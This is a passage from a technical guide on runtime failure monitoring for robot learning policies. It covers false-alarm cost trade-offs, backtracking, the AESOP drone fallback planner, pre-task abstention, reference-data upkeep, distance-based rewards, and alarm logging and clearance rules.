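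The team also calculated when stopping and restarting saves time. Suppose the kitchen arm fails 10 of 100 attempts, stopping a failed attempt early saves 20 seconds, and a false alarm wastes 90 seconds on the reset and the repeated attempt. Catching all ten failures saves 200 seconds. If the monitor interrupts a share f of the 90 successful attempts, false alarms waste 90 × 90 × f, or 8,100f seconds, so the monitor saves time only if f is below about 2.5%. In the team's simulations, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3% for a detector that caught every failure immediately. One simple monitor, tuned for 5% false alarms, made the average task take longer than never intervening.

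These limits account for time and resets but not damage. If each failure in the example also broke a glass that took ten minutes to clean up, stopping early would save 620 seconds per failure, and a false-alarm rate of about 77% would be acceptable. An engineer should estimate how much damage and delay a failure would cause before choosing a target false-alarm rate.

False alarms are more tolerable when the response is less disruptive. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026), a robot arm retraces its recent motion and tries again. A failure predictor trained on labelled rollouts triggers the backtracking, but a distance monitor could do the same. On ten long simulated tasks, backtracking prevented 19% to 48% of failures, depending on the policy. Extra time alone doesn't explain this, because the policies without backtracking had the same time limit.

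The gain was small or absent where the policy already did well. On one set of tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded 124 times as often as it failed, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would outweigh rescuing every failure. Retracing also reopens the gripper if the arm moves back past the point where it grasped an object, so the robot could drop a full mug.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. *ForkCast* (2026) notes, for example, that a hidden object may call for a new camera view, while a displaced object may call for a corrected arm motion. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) uses the policy's features to find the last familiar frame, then plans a recovery from there in simulated images before the arm moves.

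### Keeping options open while a language model reasons

A distance monitor can raise an alarm within a few hundredths of a second but can't determine whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous. A large language model often can, but it may take seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines the two and was tested on drones.

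An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model turns the list into a feature vector. The monitor compares this vector with vectors from ordinary flights. If the similarity is too low, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and chooses whether to continue or use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field or a car park.

Meanwhile, the controller plans a path to each fallback and requires all the paths to share the same first section. That section lasts as long as the language model might take to answer, which is 1.5 seconds in the simulation. The drone follows it while waiting, so every fallback is still within reach when the answer arrives. The drone usually slows down and descends a little.

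In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen landing site every time. An earlier planner that did not account for the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that planned a fallback only after recognising the danger succeeded in 15%. On a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast monitor, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the drone being tested went to a different spot.

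The 100% measures whether the drone reached the chosen site, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test with written scenes, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Newer models would probably choose better, but response time still matters. Queried from the drone's own computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, both well over the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation. At its speed of 2.5 metres a second, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. AESOP's guarantee doesn't cover late answers, so the engineer also needs to set a default response for when time runs out.

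The fast monitor also needs varied reference data. In simulated driving with CLIP image features, its false-alarm rate was 5% when the stored images covered the test routes and 57% when they didn't. Using features of written scene descriptions avoided this problem, because an ordinary street has much the same description on a new route.

### Acting, reasoning or declining before the first move

In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo and colleagues use the distance to decide, before the robot moves, whether it should act, reason first or decline the task. If it reasons, the vision-language part of the policy describes the scene and lists steps towards the goal. The system adds this text to the instruction and computes the distance again, and the robot proceeds only if the new distance indicates a familiar task.

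In 1,440 simulated attempts with two policies, the robot declined 682, of which 641 would have failed, so only 6% of its refusals were unnecessary. On a real arm, it declined 40 of 90 attempts, and 34 of those would have failed. The average time per attempt fell from 171 to 71 seconds, mostly because the arm no longer spent minutes on tasks it would have failed.

Successes also rose, by 23 in 720 attempts with SmolVLA and 48 in 720 with π₀, but some of this increase is probably chance. In one test with π₀, successes rose from 1 to 7 out of 30, but only 3 of the attempts that went ahead had used extra reasoning, so at least 4 of the successes came from the unchanged policy. The evidence for savings from declining attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence for gains from reasoning.

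Choosing to act delays the first movement by about 0.5 seconds, and reasoning delays it by 1.6. These delays are harmless for an arm at rest, but 1.6 seconds would add 2.4 metres to the stopping distance of the wheeled robot above. The system also makes no further checks once the task begins, so it can't react if someone reaches into the workspace.

### Keeping the reference data up to date

An engineer can use every alarm to improve the monitor or the policy, as long as they decide separately whether to add the flagged case to the monitor's reference data and whether to add it to the policy's training data. The first makes similar cases look normal to the monitor, and the second changes how the robot behaves.

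Successful rollouts on the checked cloth can go into the reference data, but images of the arm knocking over the drinking glass must stay out, or the monitor will stop flagging the hazard. The remedy there is to record demonstrations of the arm reaching around the glass and retrain the policy. Images of a greasy lens belong in a test set, because the remedy is to clean the lens. It also makes sense to keep some examples of every kind out of both the reference data and the policy's training data, to check later versions of the monitor.

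Engineers may also need to review old demonstrations. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) traces successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them, which can help an engineer decide what to remove or what to record more of.

After retraining the policy, the engineer must recompute the reference features and set a new threshold. A new camera also requires new reference images. If its colours are warmer, for example, its pictures will still look abnormal when compared with features recomputed from the old camera's images. Changes to the gripper, tools or workspace can also make new reference images necessary. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that failure detectors calibrated only in the original conditions can warn late or miss failures after a shift, and recommends including deliberately altered rollouts in calibration.

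### Distance as a training reward

O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, use the distance to improve the policy. They let π₀.₅ attempt each task 50 times and give every frame a reward equal to the negative of its average distance from the ten nearest training images. A second network learns to predict the total reward from each frame onwards. The steps that most exceed this prediction get the label "positive", and after further training the policy receives that label whenever it acts.

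On a real two-armed robot, success at unplugging a network cable rose from 46% to 87%. The same method with a reward based only on success or failure reached 72%. The 87% can't be exact, since there were 50 attempts, and with so few, the gap between the two rewards could be chance. In simulation, average success rose from 75.1% before training to 78.4% with the first reward and 77.2% with the success-or-failure reward.

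Including feature-space distance in the reward helped little when the problem wasn't visible to the camera. Most failures to remove a pen lid happened because a grasp that looked correct slipped, and the success rate was 52%, compared with 48% for the simpler reward. A policy could also earn a good reward by staying in familiar positions and never finishing the task, so the team kept a large penalty for failed attempts.

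Training a policy to keep the distance small may also make the distance less useful as a monitor, because the new policy might fail without increasing it. The engineer should test the distance again on the new policy's failures before relying on it for alarms.

### What to record and who may clear an alarm

For each alarm, the log should contain:

- the time, score and threshold, and the versions of the policy, monitor and reference data;
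- the images, joint readings and instruction from several seconds before and after;
- the hardware readings and any recent change of sensor, tool or workspace;
- the robot's response, and the time from the first high score to the start of that response;
- the outcome, including near misses and attempts that succeeded anyway;
- who cleared the alarm, on what evidence, and what changed afterwards.

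Who can clear an alarm should depend on how the robot responded to it. A robot that has only slowed down can speed up by itself once its scores return to normal. It can also retry a task, but only a fixed number of times, because repeated attempts add wear and risk. After a full stop, a trained operator should check that the area is clear, the load is stable and the task still makes sense before clearing the alarm. If a hardware check failed, a technician should clear the alarm after the repair. Only the engineer responsible for the monitor should change its threshold or reference data, and never just to get a stopped robot moving again.
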